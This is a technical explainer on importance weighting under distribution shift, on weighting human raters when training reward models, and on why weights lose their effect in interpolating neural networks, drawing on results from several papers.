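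### Estimating the weights

The birth-weight study also had to estimate its weights, as developers almost always do. A common approach is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. With equal numbers of each, the ideal classifier gives input $x$ a probability $p = p_T(x)/(p_T(x)+p_S(x))$ of coming from the target, and the odds $p/(1-p)$ equal the importance weight. Small errors in $p$ matter when it is near 1, because an increase from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the weight from 49 to 99.

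Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, avoid estimating the full ratio. They sort each feature into ten bins and look for the weights closest to uniform that give every bin its target share, which is the same adjustment as raking. They also match the distribution of the model's predictions, which ties the weights to the model whose errors they want to estimate. Matching too little, such as only a feature's mean, can fail badly because two populations can have the same mean and no values in common.

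Matching the source data to the target on irrelevant features also wastes data. Suppose 10% of source prompts and 50% of target prompts begin with a greeting. Prompts with a greeting get a weight of 5 and the rest get 0.56, which reduces the effective sample size to 36% of the data. If the greeting doesn't affect which answer is better, the developer has lost almost two-thirds of the effective sample for no benefit.

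Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, first train a network to compress each input into a few features that predict the label, then estimate the weights from those features alone. Their error bound depends on the number of learned features instead of the number of original ones. With 100 original features, 5 learned ones and their smoothness parameter set to 2, halving the bound takes about 23 times as much data, compared with $2^{52}$ times as much without the compression. Their method had the highest average accuracy of four variants across six classification datasets.

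The guarantee assumes that the learned features keep everything relevant to the answer. That assumption could well fail with preference data. If source raters ignore religious language, a network trained on their choices may discard it and give the same features to two prompts that target users would judge differently, which turns a covariate shift into a concept shift.

### Do flexible models need weights?

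A large neural network can represent a very wide range of relations, so Shimodaira's result suggests that it may not need weights. Some theory supports this. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, studied a network with a random, fixed first layer and a trained output layer. They used no importance weights and found that once the model had more parameters than examples, adding further parameters never increased its error under covariate shift. Experiments by Byrd and Lipton (2019) also support this, because the effect of weights on a deep network faded during training.

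Gogolashvili and colleagues reply that most of the theoretical results come from well-specified cases, where the model can represent the true function and nobody should expect weights to help. In the analysis by Tripuraneni and colleagues, for example, the true relation is linear. Gogolashvili and colleagues instead studied kernel ridge regression, in which the kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs, determines which functions the model can represent. As the data grows, the fitted function approaches the best approximation the model can represent. If the model can represent the true function, all reasonable weights lead to it. Otherwise, the best approximation depends on the weights. Unweighted training then approaches the best function for the training distribution, and only importance weights lead to the best one for the deployment distribution.

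It is less clear how far this applies to very flexible models. The proof assumes that the model contains a best approximation to the true function. For kernels that can approximate any function arbitrarily closely, this assumption holds only if the model already contains the true function. The proof therefore shows a need for weights only in more limited models, such as linear ones and certain approximations of finite-width networks. Liu and Guo go further and describe the 2023 analysis as confined to well-specified settings. Their own results cover functions too irregular for the model to contain, but give convergence rates for weighted training and don't establish that unweighted training would fail.

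Amoukou and colleagues tested both kinds of model on 292 shifts, made by splitting income, credit and health datasets on one feature at a time. They kept the original model and added small corrective models fitted to weighted source data. With flexible tree-based models, the corrections improved target performance by 11% to 24% on average, depending on how harmful the shift was. The same corrections without weights improved it by 9% to 24%, so most of the gain came from the additional training. As Shimodaira's result predicts, weighting mattered more with linear models, where weighted corrections improved performance by 25% to 57% and unweighted ones by at most about 4%.

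Retraining the tree-based models from scratch on the weighted data made them 51% to 65% worse than the originals, while retraining without weights made little difference. The datasets were all tables, so the percentages probably don't apply to language models. Still, correcting an existing model seems much safer than training a new one that depends mostly on a few heavily weighted examples.

### Who asks and who judges

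In preference data, the input $x$ is a prompt with two candidate answers, and $y$ is the rater's choice. If users ask about different things than the raters saw, but would make the same choices as the raters when given the same prompt and answers, weighting the prompts is the right correction. The weights matter most for a reward model that can't fit every topic at once, such as a small one that learns a single preference for short answers across all topics. A larger model that learns a separate preference for each topic needs them less, provided it has enough examples of each.

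A change of judges is different. Let $g$ be the rater's group. The choices in the source are a mixture,

$$p_S(y \mid x) = \sum_g p_S(g \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, g),$$

and the loss with prompt weights is

$$\sum_x p_S(x)\,w(x) \sum_y p_S(y \mid x)\,\ell(x,y).$$

The weight multiplies the whole inner sum, so it changes how much a prompt counts but not the mixture of judgments about that prompt.

In the earlier example of a message about a loss, 20% of source raters choose the spiritual reply, but 60% of target users would. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the spiritual reply's score is 1.39 below the secular one's for source raters but would be 0.41 above it for target users. Giving this prompt a thousand times the weight only makes the model fit the source raters' difference more precisely, and that difference is wrong for the target users.

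To correct the mixture, the weight has to include the rater's group:

$$w(x,g) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)} \times \frac{p_T(g \mid x)}{p_S(g \mid x)}.$$

The second factor can vary by prompt. Religious users might be 60% of all users but 90% of those who write about a bereavement. If 20% of the source raters who judged a bereavement prompt are religious, their ratings need a weight of 4.5 on that prompt rather than 3.

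Shimodaira's result helps explain how weighting raters differs from the MRP-like method, which gives the reward model the group as an input. A reward model without that input is misspecified, since no single score can match two groups that disagree. Making it larger doesn't help, because the missing information is about the rater, not the text. Weights on raters should therefore still matter for a large reward model, unless it memorizes individual labels. A model that receives the group can represent both groups' judgments, so weights mostly add variance.

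Neither method corrects concept shift within a group. Amoukou and colleagues note that when source and target labels are incompatible, no reweighting method can be expected to adapt a model reliably. In another of their tests, they changed one feature and raised the share of positive labels from 20% in the source to 50% in the target. Their weighted corrections improved the tree-based models by 6% to 18%, while corrections fitted to labeled target data improved them by 37% to 50%. When judgments may have changed, collecting some target users' judgments probably helps more than refining the weights.

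### How reward errors grow during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds another shift, because it moves the language model's answers away from those the raters compared. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the damage this can do. Let $r^*$ be the reward the developer wants, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $e$ be the reward model's error. $D_{\text{train}}$ is the distribution of prompts and answers in the reward model's training data, and $D_\theta$ is the distribution of deployment prompts paired with the trained language model's answers.

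The quantity of interest is the average error over $D_\theta$. The importance-weighting identity rewrites it as a weighted average over $D_{\text{train}}$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares, then gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{D_\theta}[e]\big| \le C(\theta)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}[e^2]}, \qquad C(\theta) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{D_\theta}{D_{\text{train}}}\right)^2\right]}.$$

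The coverage coefficient $C(\theta)$ is the square root of the second moment of the weights, which also governs the variance of weighted training. It equals 1 when the two distributions match. Tang and colleagues show that $C(\theta)$ is at most the product of one coefficient for the change in prompts and another for the change in answers.

In the pharmacy example, the prompt coefficient is $\sqrt{8.4}$, or about 2.9. Suppose the trained language model behaves as if it drew 16 answers from the original model and kept the one with the highest score. The answer coefficient is then $16/\sqrt{31}$, also about 2.9. The product of the two coefficients is about 8.3, so a reward model with a root mean square error of 0.05 on its training distribution could misjudge the average reward in deployment by up to 0.42 on a scale of 0 to 1.

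The bound is a worst case, and errors in opposite directions may cancel. But reinforcement learning favors answers with high scores, including those that score too high by mistake, so the errors are unlikely to be random. The bound is also hard to evaluate, since pairwise choices do not usually reveal the error relative to $r^*$. The practical implication is to collect new comparisons on prompts and answers like those in deployment, which lowers the coefficient directly.

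The bound assumes that raters and users share the same reward, $r^*$. If users have a different reward, the guarantee needs an extra term of up to the average gap between the two rewards on the deployed model's answers. That term remains even if the reward model fits the source raters perfectly and its training data covers every kind of prompt and answer.

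## What weights on raters can and cannot change in a combined preference

Weighting raters changes how much each rater's choices count, but choices are a poor measure of how much an answer matters to someone. A reward model trained on pooled comparisons can therefore rank two answers in the opposite order from the raters' average utility, even when the weights match the target population exactly.

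### A choice rate is not an average utility

In the Bradley–Terry model, a rater whose utility for X exceeds their utility for Y by $d$ chooses X with probability $\sigma(d)$. A gap of 1 gives a probability of 0.73, 2.5 gives 0.92, and 6 gives 0.998. Once a rater almost always chooses the same answer, a stronger preference barely changes the data.

Suppose 65% of raters favor X over Y by 1 unit of utility and 35% favor Y by 2.5. The pooled choice rate for X is

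$$0.65\,\sigma(1) + 0.35\,\sigma(-2.5) = 0.475 + 0.027 = 0.502.$$

The reward model fits the 0.502 rate by scoring X about 0.007 above Y. But the average utility gap is $0.65 \times 1 - 0.35 \times 2.5 = -0.225$, which favors Y. More data wouldn't correct the ranking, since 0.502 is the true rate.

Weighting the raters can correct the result for this question. Any weight above about 1.01 on the minority reverses the ranking, and a weight of 1.45 makes the score difference equal the average gap of −0.225. Problems arise when the same two groups judge other questions. In the table, a positive gap favors X.

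| Question | Majority's gap | Minority's gap | Average gap | Rate for X, equal weights | Rate for X, minority × 1.45 | Minority weight that reproduces the average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −2.5 | −0.225 | 0.502 | 0.444 | 1.45 |
| 2 | +1 | −1.5 | +0.125 | 0.539 | 0.491 | 1.06 |
| 3 | +2 | −6 | −0.8 | 0.573 | 0.496 | 3.45 |

On question 2, the unweighted model correctly prefers X, but the weight of 1.45 makes it prefer Y. A weight of 1.2 would rank the answers correctly on questions 1 and 2. No single weight works for all three questions, because question 2 requires a weight of at most 1.35 and question 3 requires at least 1.42.

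The example also assumes that a unit of utility means the same thing for everyone. Comparisons show how strongly raters feel only through how consistently they choose, so a careless rater looks indifferent and a meticulous rater looks like someone who cares a great deal.

### What pooling estimates when there are many answers

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. It proves that with hidden context, training ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats another. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

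In one example, a college admissions chatbot learns from the preferences of students who mostly come from high-income families. Most of the students would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, but the few who need it would benefit greatly. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, even though mentioning it has higher expected utility. Pooling preferences ranks answers by expected utility if the variation from hidden context, such as family income, is independent and identically distributed across answers, except for some unusual distributions. The Pell Grant example does not meet this condition because the disagreement is concentrated on one answer.

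No algorithm given only anonymous choices can always recover the ranking by expected utility, even with unlimited data. A developer who recorded income could give the low-income students more weight, but couldn't tell from pooled choice rates how much more to give them.

Hidden context can also be the labeling criterion. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. A model trained only on the helpfulness half preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time. One trained only on the harmlessness half did so 4% of the time but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. A model trained on both halves preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, and reweighting the halves would presumably move that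 rate between the two extremes. They instead trained a model to predict a distribution of scores for each answer, then judged answers by the low end of that distribution. This cut the rate to 13%, with helpfulness accuracy of 66% compared with 68% for the standard combined model.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a mixture of Bradley–Terry raters is generally not itself a Bradley–Terry rater. Suppose half the raters put A 2 units above B and B 2 units above C, and the other half are indifferent among all three. The pooled log-odds are 0.80 for A over B and 0.80 for B over C, so a single set of scores would imply 1.60 for A over C, but the actual figure is 1.05. Because the reward model is misspecified, it fits best on the pairs that raters see most often.

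The mix of candidate answers therefore also affects the combined preference, though less visibly than rater weights do. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, one type of user assigns three answers utilities of 6, 1 and 4, and an equally common type assigns them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average utility, and DPO ranks it highest when the third answer makes up 2% of the candidates. At 4%, DPO ranks the first answer highest, though the raters' utilities and weights are the same. Shirali and colleagues also estimated group preferences on 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, and for 306 of them, some change in the mix of candidates altered the Borda ranking. Rater weights tuned on one set of candidate answers may therefore not suit another.

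### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss with a ratio they call distortion: the best average utility that any permitted model could achieve, divided by what the trained model achieves, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a user chooses X over Y with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(X)-u(Y)))$, so a larger $\beta$ means more consistent choices. If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

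$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is about 2.5 when $\beta = 5$.

The proof uses a more extreme version of question 1. In it, 1% of users give one special answer a utility of 1 and everything else 0, while the other 99% give the special answer 0 and everything else about 0.004. At $\beta = 5$, every answer wins half its comparisons, even though the special answer's average utility is 2.5 times as high as any other's. Giving the 1% more weight would make their favorite win more than half, but the developer would need to know who they were.

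Some of the loss comes from the training method rather than the data. When $\beta$ is large, RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, have a distortion of at least about $\beta$, which is twice the lower bound. Their distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$ when the trained model has to stay close to a reference model. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) looks for a model that no permitted alternative would beat in pairwise comparisons, and its distortion matches the lower bound exactly. A developer might gain more from changing the aggregation method than from adjusting weights within RLHF.

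### What rater records make possible

Even a small amount of information about raters helps. If the pooled labels favor X over Y half the time, everyone might be indifferent, or half the raters might always choose X and half always Y. A second label from the same rater distinguishes the two cases. Shirali and colleagues use such linked labels to estimate how much the utility gap varies between people, then add a correction for it to the DPO loss. They show that standard estimation methods cannot do this with anonymous labels.

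If every pair has a label from each type of user and the types are equally common, DPO can learn the average exactly by training only on unanimous pairs. Suppose two types have gaps of 1 and −2.5. Both choose X with probability 0.055 and both choose Y with probability 0.249, so the odds of X among unanimous pairs are 0.223, or $e^{-1.5}$, where −1.5 is the sum of the two gaps. In this example, the method discards 70% of the pairs. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, every loss of this direct kind that learns the average must discard all disagreements.

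Their practical alternative, which resembles the MRP-like method, is to train a reward model for each type, average the scores, and relabel the data with the result. The weights then apply to utilities instead of choices, so plain population shares of 65% and 35% give the right answer on all three questions in the table.

### When reweighting can reach the desired model

Developers who know which rater gave each label may still prefer to train a single model on weighted comparisons. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, worked out which models they can reach this way. Let $z$ be a query, meaning a prompt with two candidate answers, and let the vector $\alpha_z$ list how the answers differ on a fixed set of features. Person $n$ has a preference vector $\theta_n$, and their utility gap on the query is $\alpha_z^\top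 \theta_n$. A model with parameters $\theta$ chooses the first answer with probability $\sigma(\alpha_z^\top\theta)$. Its impact is

$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{deployment}}\left[\alpha_z\left(\sigma(\alpha_z^\top \theta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right],$$

the features it delivers across deployment queries, compared with choosing at random. Person $n$'s welfare is then $\theta_n^\top \psi(\theta)$. Because the average runs over deployment queries, the same model can help a group in one product and harm it in another.

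Suppose a model chooses answers at the rates its scores imply. If training and deployment have the same mix of queries, pooled training has the same effect as picking a random rater for each query and following that rater's choice. On question 1, such a model gives X about 50.2% of the time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) instead considers policies optimized to win, and shows that when two groups are nearly tied, RLHF and NLHF both always choose the slightly larger group's answer. For such a policy, raising the minority's weight on question 1 from 1.01 to 1.02 would switch it from always giving X to always giving Y.

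The appendix on recoverability treats two cases. In the first, the developer knows the raters' identities and may set different weights for every query. A model $\theta$ is recoverable if, for each query $z$, there are nonnegative weights $\pi(n \mid z)$ that sum to 1 over the raters and satisfy

$$\sigma(\alpha_z^\top\theta) = \sum_n \pi(n \mid z)\,\sigma(\alpha_z^\top\theta_n).$$

Such weights exist exactly when, on every query, the model's gap $\alpha_z^\top\theta$ lies between the smallest and largest gaps among the raters. Any weighted average of the raters' preference vectors meets this condition, including the one that represents average utility. For the three questions in the table, the developer would use minority weights of 1.45, 1.06 and 3.45.

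In the second case, the labels are anonymous, so every rater has a weight of $1/N$ on every query. At most one model reproduces all the pooled choice rates (counting models as the same if they give the same choice rates on the training queries). There may be none, as in the example with A, B and C, and training then produces a compromise.

These results assume that utilities are linear in the chosen features, that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that training reaches the optimum on unlimited data. The range condition also means that if every rater prefers the more flattering of two answers, no weights can produce a model that prefers the other.

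Most weighting schemes fall between the two cases because they use raters' identities but give each person one fixed weight, as census weights do. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the resulting impact is the weighted average of the impacts of each person's own ideal-fitting model, $\sum_n \lambda_n \psi(\theta_n)$, where $\lambda_n$ is person $n$'s weight. This generally differs from the impact of a model with the average preferences, which is why 1.45 works on question 1 and fails on question 2. Raters can also benefit from exaggerating under fixed weights. A rater who answers more consistently than their true preferences warrant pulls the model toward their side, and the benefit grows in proportion to their weight.

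Weights that vary by query avoid the averaging problem, but to calculate them the developer needs to know each group's utility gap on each query. A developer who knows those gaps can average the scores directly, so the recoverability result is more useful for showing what weights could do than for setting them.

### Choosing whose utilities to average

The weight of 1.45 overcorrects on question 2 only if each person should count equally. If each group should count equally, the average gap is −0.25 and Y is the right answer. The choice of target weights depends on why the developer consults raters. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' judgment, supplying evidence, and holding authority. Coyne sees little reason to weight groups when raters only extend the designers' judgment.

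Proportional weights give every person the same influence. They suit raters who supply evidence about what a community believes, or who have authority as a sample of the public. Shirali and colleagues treat the average over users as the natural target and say that unequal weights need strong justification, though they accept that a policymaker might favor disadvantaged people. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* also seeks proportionality in the model's behavior, so that a group of 51% doesn't shut out one of 49%. This is attractive for matters of taste but makes less sense for drug doses, because nobody benefits if the model gives a wrong dose as often as raters chose it.

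Equal group weights give each group the same influence, whatever its size. This can help because, as Coyne notes, sometimes only people in a particular situation can foresee how an answer would harm them. In that case, including a wide range of raters matters more than matching each group's share of the population. A minority may also deserve more influence than its numbers provide. But the result depends on how the groups are defined. Splitting the minority in the example into two groups would raise its total share from one half to two thirds.

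A developer can also protect whichever group fares worst. Coyne categorizes training that prioritizes the group with the highest loss as authority, because its proponents defend it as fair treatment of groups. Shirali and colleagues object that comparisons don't determine who is worst off, because they reveal only differences in utility. Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring welfare relative to random choice, but they still have to compare the size of different people's gains. They show that guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of welfare is equivalent to adding weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it.

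Those people need not belong to the minority. Suppose the three questions in the table are equally common, and the model always gives the answer with the higher average utility. Relative to random choice, the minority gains 3.5 units in total and the majority loses 1. The worse-off group does best if the model chooses X on questions 1 and 2, and Y seven times out of eight on question 3, which leaves each group 0.25 units better off than under random choice. These choices correspond to weights of 75% on the majority's utility and 25% on the minority's, so protecting the worst-off group here means giving the minority less weight than its population share. In data from 2,387 people who compared chatbot answers, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that maximizing average utility left some people worse off than random choice would. Welfare floors prevented this but lowered the average.

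The last position is to give different groups different answers instead of seeking one combined preference. It assumes that raters speak for themselves and that the answers mainly affect them. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that uses one comparison per user to learn a single policy conditioned on group membership. As data accumulates, every group gets the best distortion guarantee that Gölz and colleagues proved possible for a whole population, even when groups overlap. The guarantee approaches 1 for a group whose members share a favorite answer, if the policy is allowed to give that answer. The developer has to define the groups in advance and know each user's groups in training and deployment. Small groups still need many raters.

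Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on comparisons simulated from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served of six overlapping groups, the method's average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF trained on everyone. Choosing a coffee at random scored 1.12, so learning a single preference for the whole population served that group worse than random choice.

Conditioning on group membership cannot improve the worst-case guarantee if membership carries no information about preferences. It also does not settle questions where the answer affects people other than the user. Two users who ask how to make a weapon may belong to groups with different views on refusals, but the people at risk are not part of either conversation. Shirali and colleagues give safety and widely accepted truths as cases where a single policy for everyone may be preferable.

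## Whether weights still matter in large neural networks

In the earlier example, a straight line could not pass through all three points of a curve, so the weights determined where it fitted badly. A parabola passes through all three. Its error at each point is zero, and multiplying zero by 1/6, 1 or 6 changes nothing, so every set of positive weights leads to the same parabola. Large neural networks can often interpolate too, meaning they fit every training example perfectly. Fitting one example better then doesn't require fitting another worse, so there is no trade-off for the weights to affect.

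A network can usually fit every example in many ways. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) showed why, for squared error, the weights often don't affect which of these solutions training finds. In a linear model with more parameters than examples, each training step changes the parameters by a combination of the training inputs, and the weights affect only how much each input contributes. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one total change of this kind fits every example, so any weighting that brings the training error to zero must end there, though it may take a different path.

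### Why the boundary ends up in the same place

Classifiers need a different argument, because their usual loss never reaches zero. If an example's score is on the correct side of the boundary by $z$, its logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$, which is close to $e^{-z}$ when $z$ is large. Scaling up all the scores lowers this loss, so training keeps increasing them long after the model classifies every example correctly.

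Suppose a classifier decides which prompts a chatbot should refuse. It places every prompt on a line, with one harmless training prompt at 3 and one harmful one at 7, and refuses everything above a boundary $b$. A prompt at $x$ has the score $a(x-b)$, where the slope $a$ grows during training. With equal weights, the best boundary is at 5 for any slope. If the harmful prompt has a weight of 100, the boundary should minimize

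$$e^{-a(b-3)} + 100\,e^{-a(7-b)},$$

which gives $b = 5 - 2.3/a$. At a slope of 2, the boundary is at 3.85, and the classifier refuses a new, harmless prompt at 4.5. At a slope of 10, the boundary is at 4.77, and the chatbot answers that prompt. At a slope of 100, it is at 4.98. A weight of 100 has the same effect as subtracting 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100) from the harmful prompt's $z$, and this constant matters less and less as the scores grow.

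The limit of 5 is the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest examples on either side. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) briefly explains why weights can't move it. Giving an example a weight of 100 is equivalent to including 100 copies of it, and copies in the same place don't change which examples are nearest.

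Unlike downweighting an example, deleting it can change where the boundary ends up. If the data also included a harmless prompt at 1, deleting the one at 3 would move the maximum-margin boundary from 5 to 4. Giving the prompt at 3 a weight of 0.001 would leave the boundary at 5 if training continued long enough.

### An effect that fades during training

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019), Byrd and Lipton examined how weighting affects practical networks. They trained an image classifier on 5,000 cat images and 5,000 dog images, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256, and tracked the share of test images it labeled as dogs. Early in training, this share followed the weights. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), the share had no clear relation to the weights.

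Models trained with different weights also mostly agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of runs that differed only in their random starting point. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 82% is based on majority votes over nine runs, which removes some randomness. But changing the weights didn't produce very different classifiers.

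Weights can have little effect even when the classes aren't cleanly separable. Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, and the weights still made little difference because the network could memorize the wrong labels too.

Regularization, which limits how closely a model fits its training data, changed the result in some cases. L2 regularization penalizes large parameters, which stops the scores from growing without limit, and it restored part of the weights' effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not limit the scores and restored none of the effect. This matches the example above, where the weight matters as long as the slope stays small. Weights are also hard to interpret as a result, because the effect of a 10:1 weight depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty.

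When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the training images of one class, the network predicted that class less often, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance.

Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat and dog experiment with weights from 128:1 to 1:128. The models' predictions converged by about epoch 230. L2 regularization again restored some of the effect when the classes were the same size, but it didn't help when one class was underrepresented. Vo also tested a covariate shift, but every model, including one trained without shift, scored about 50% on a two-way choice, which is chance level, so that test provides little evidence about weighting.

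### How far the proofs reach

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proved that if some boundary separates the classes, a linear classifier approaches the maximum-margin boundary for any weights within fixed positive limits. Convergence is very slow. The paper's bound on the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of training steps, so halving the bound means squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to a million. If no boundary separates the classes, the weights affect the final solution.

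The result for neural networks is weaker. As regularization approaches zero, the size of the margin stops depending on how the training examples are weighted, but two networks with equal margins can still classify new inputs differently.

Some methods change the weights during training, for example by raising them on examples the model currently gets wrong. Zhai and colleagues use the term "generalized reweighting" for every method that minimizes a weighted loss, whether the weights are fixed or changing. They proved that with squared error, any such method gives a very wide network almost the same predictions as unweighted training, as long as the weights settle at positive values and training continues long enough. They proved a similar result for linear models trained with logistic loss.

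Regularization makes the weights matter only if it is strong enough to make the model fit the training data noticeably worse. If a regularized wide network's squared error on the training data falls below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of the unweighted network by an amount of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$.

These theorems don't cover early stopping. Very wide networks also behave almost like linear models, but practical networks may not. Finally, the theorems assume that every training example's weight stays above zero, so they don't apply to discarding data.

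Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss function. They replace the exponential tail $e^{-z}$ with one that falls more slowly, such as $1/z$. In the refusal example, the boundary $b$ then minimizes $1/(b-3) + 100/(7-b)$ for any slope, because scaling up the scores shrinks both terms by the same factor. The boundary is therefore at 3.36, and longer training doesn't move it back to 5.

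They tested the new loss on cats and dogs with a 10:1 imbalance and on a small set of celebrity photos, and kept training after reaching 100% training accuracy. Weighting improved accuracy with the new loss but had little effect with the usual one. When both were weighted, the new loss was up to 9% more accurate. Raising the importance weights to a power of 1.5 or 2 worked better than using them unchanged, and in their theoretical setting, a 10:1 imbalance requires a weight of about $10^3$. The methods described earlier for misspecified models use powers below 1 to reduce noise, so the right adjustment depends on whether the model interpolates.

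### Training for the worst group

Instead of choosing weights in advance, a developer can train the model to do as well as possible on whichever group it currently handles worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied this method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). It solves

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big],$$

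where $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises it when the group's loss is high, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. The developer doesn't need to know the target mix of groups, because the loss on any mix is an average of the group losses and can't exceed the largest.

Researchers usually test such methods on datasets where an irrelevant attribute predicts the label for most examples. Each combination of label and attribute is a group.

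- Waterbirds contains 4,795 training images of land birds and waterbirds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The background usually matches the bird, and the smallest group has 56 images.
- CelebA contains 162,770 celebrity photos. The task is to recognize blond hair, and only 1,387 photos show blond men.
- MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences that agree, contradict each other or do neither. Words like "never" are much more common in contradictions.
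- CivilComments contains online comments that people labeled as toxic or not. Comments that mention groups such as Muslims or LGBT people have the toxic label more often.

With standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues' networks fitted almost all the training data, so group DRO had little training error left to reduce. On CelebA, worst-group test accuracy was 41.1% with or without it, but on Waterbirds, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9%. With early stopping, group DRO reached worst-group accuracies of 86.0% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI, with average accuracy at most about 3 points below that of ordinary training.

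They also compared group DRO with upweighting, which draws every group equally often. After tuning, upweighting came fairly close on the two image datasets, scoring 88.0% and 83.3% to group DRO's 91.4% and 88.9%. On MultiNLI it scored 64.8%, lower than ordinary training's 66.4%, apparently because it overemphasized a rare group. They proved that when the loss is convex, some set of fixed weights gives the same solution as group DRO. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so such weights may not exist for them.

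Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested simpler methods on all four datasets in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. Subsampling discards examples until every group is the same size as the smallest. The last column gives the average drop in accuracy when they allowed only weak regularization and no early stopping.

| Training method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Points lost with weak regularization |
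|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 9.4 |
| Upweighting groups | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 12.0 |
| Subsampling groups | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 1.5 |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 10.3 |

Ordinary training did far better on CelebA in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments than in the 2019 study, where it reached a worst-group accuracy of 47.8% after tuning. Idrissi and colleagues tuned more settings, so a weak baseline may explain part of the earlier gains.

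Even well-tuned methods need group labels in the validation data. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, the methods lost 10 to 24 points.

The effect of balancing also depends on what is balanced. On CivilComments, discarding nontoxic comments until they matched the number of toxic ones cut worst-group accuracy to 51.2%, about 10 points below ordinary training. This removed about 87% of the nontoxic comments regardless of whom they mentioned, so some groups may have had few examples left.

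### Why discarding data can beat upweighting

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that upweighting can be less effective in larger models. On CelebA, the smallest upweighted network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Wider networks had lower average error, but their worst-group error rose above 60%.

Their explanation is that large models tend to learn solutions that require memorizing fewer examples. Suppose a dataset has 950 birds on their usual background and 50 on the other one. A model that relies on the background has to memorize the 50 exceptions. A model that relies on the bird's appearance might misclassify 10% of the images, perhaps because some birds are hard to see, and would have to memorize those 100. Relying on the background requires less memorization, so the model learns to do that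 and fails on new birds on the unusual background.

Giving each exception 19 times the weight balances the groups in the loss, but a network still has to memorize 50 examples if it relies on the background and 100 if it relies on the bird. Discarding 900 of the usual images leaves 50 of each kind. Relying on the bird then requires memorizing only 10 examples, while relying on the background still requires memorizing 50.

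In Sagawa and colleagues' linear analysis, the maximum-margin solution separates the examples by a fixed margin using the smallest possible parameters, and each memorized example makes those parameters larger. Their simulations support this analysis, with larger models doing worse on the minority when 90% of the data came from the majority groups, but better when the groups were balanced.

Subsampling also worked well on the real data. A large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of CelebA had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best upweighted network, which used all the data. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%.

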